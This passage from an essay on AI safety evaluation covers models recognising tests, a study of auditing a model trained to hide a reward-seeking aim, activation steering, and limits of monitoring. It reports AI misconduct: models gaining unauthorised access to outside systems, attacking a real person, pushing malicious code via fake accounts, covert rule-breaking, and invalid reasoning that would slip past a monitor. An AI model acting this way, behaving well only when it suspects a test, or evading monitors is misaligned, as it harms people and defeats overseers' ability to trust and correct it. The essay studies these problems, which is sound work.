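Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but we should expect different things of them. If GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to continue, its score could get worse once the task became easier or the model more capable. OpenAI's later models did score worse. Opus 4.8's score may also be too favourable, because the model ran out of room for reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

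The reasons in the last column come from the models' written reasoning, which is not always a reliable guide to what they compute. Still, a developer who looked only at the scores could not have known that one zero was weaker than the other.

### Tests that models recognise

Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Improved training could explain this, but so could the models suspecting more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. The later models considered this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

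Such suspicions have become common quite quickly. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by late 2026, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one AISI test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, describes more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

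Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The Mythos 5.2 figure is lower than AISI's partly because Anthropic counted something more specific. It used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated tests, and counted those in which an internal sign of suspicion was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the online post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a developer needs that information to correct her results.

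An earlier experiment does estimate how much suspicion of a test affects behaviour. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models in situations that gave them an incentive to break rules covertly. Removing signs that the model suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%, according to the September 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Suspicion therefore reduced covert actions, but it was far from the only thing that prevented them.

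Suspicion can also distort a test in the opposite direction. A model that believes its targets are simulated may do things it would avoid if it believed they were real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated, so a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence either way.

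If the developer's model suspected a test in 96% of its 300 passes, only 12 passes show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Twelve passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, rather than 1%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the higher figure is the relevant one. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the other 288 passes provide no evidence about that behaviour, and the experiment with edited reasoning suggests that they provide some. To know how much, she would have to measure the effect of the suspicion.

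Training a model not to mention its suspicions that it is being tested would not solve the problem. Hobbhahn warns that known remedies risk making this awareness less visible rather than less common. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions an Anthropic model, Mythos, that behaved as if it recognised a test, although its written reasoning showed no sign that it had.

### Looking for a hidden aim

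If a model's answers and written reasoning can both mislead, the obvious next step is to look at its activations. Sam Marks, whose thumbs-up button example showed how two models with different aims could give the same answers, later helped test whether people could detect such an aim from the outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), he and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the scoring models used in training, even when this made its answers worse. They first trained it on invented documents about the scoring models' supposed quirks, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and to conceal its aim. It also exploited other quirks that it had seen only in the documents.

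Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the weights and the training data discovered the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find an aim that steering has left in place or concealed. However, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders and also searched the training data, which contained the invented documents, so it is unclear how much examining the model's internals helped. Including a team with access to the weights but not the training data would have made the comparison fairer. The experiment also involved only one model. The researchers had planted its aim with a great deal of text, and an aim that arose by accident might leave fewer traces.

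Anthropic has also used activation steering to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports that researchers found vectors connected with being tested or monitored and suppressed them during alignment tests. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests and instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any steering.

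So some of Mythos Preview's good behaviour probably depended on suspicion, but most of it did not. This conclusion assumes that the vectors removed the suspicion and changed nothing else. Steering vectors often have other effects, so the increase in cooperation could partly be a side effect. If the vectors left some of the suspicion intact, the test would miss part of its influence. Even an imperfect check is much better than none, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to internals to run such checks themselves.

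Anthropic now also trains Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text, which the company says makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Anthropic's interpretability team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change, which he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

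Lindsey's caution makes sense because a monitor has to both raise alarms and show that a model is safe, and the second is much harder. A translation can raise useful alarms if it is right often enough to justify a closer look. To show that a model is safe, it would have to miss almost nothing, and nobody can tell how much it misses without some other way of knowing what the model was doing.

### The case for testing and monitoring

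An anaesthetist might find this standard too demanding. Nobody can fully explain how general anaesthetics work, as was true of aspirin for its first seventy years. Anaesthesia is still very safe, because trials have established the right doses and somebody monitors the patient's breathing, blood pressure and oxygen throughout the operation. By this analogy, a developer needs good tests and monitoring, and can leave the theory of the model's internals to others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's case for control doesn't depend on such a theory either.

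There is real evidence for this view. The drop from 60% to zero among Anthropic's models is large, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest that suspicion doesn't explain everything. Models also did fairly well when UK AISI placed them in the middle of an attempt at sabotage. Opus 4.7 never actively continued it, and Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. UK AISI urges caution about these results because of test awareness and because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

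Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training. The search did not cover the AISI case. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar severity. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low failure rate, because most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an attack. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

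The comparison with anaesthetics holds only if models behave in tests as they will in use. A drug can't detect whether it is being given in a trial or an ordinary operation, but Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run much cleaner during them. The deception came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. Nobody programs a language model to recognise tests, but its test results can mislead in the same way.

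Developers can also use this remedy by checking models in real use. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in only 0.76% of its internal traffic, so such suspicions would distort observations there much less than in tests. But failures in real use harm real people, as happened with xAI's Grok.

Monitoring must also work when the model's reasoning is wrong. AI companies often monitor a model by having another model review its written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. That kind of monitoring doesn't depend on what the model says about itself, but it catches only actions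 that look unusual from outside.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work. A developer who relies on monitoring instead of a mechanistic account therefore has to keep testing the monitors as well as the models.

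Control also requires time to step in. An anaesthetist can usually correct a fall in a patient's oxygen before it does lasting damage. A bakery owner can apologise for a model's tactless reply and change the prompt. But an agent that can alter software used by millions of people might do most of its damage before anybody reads the log.
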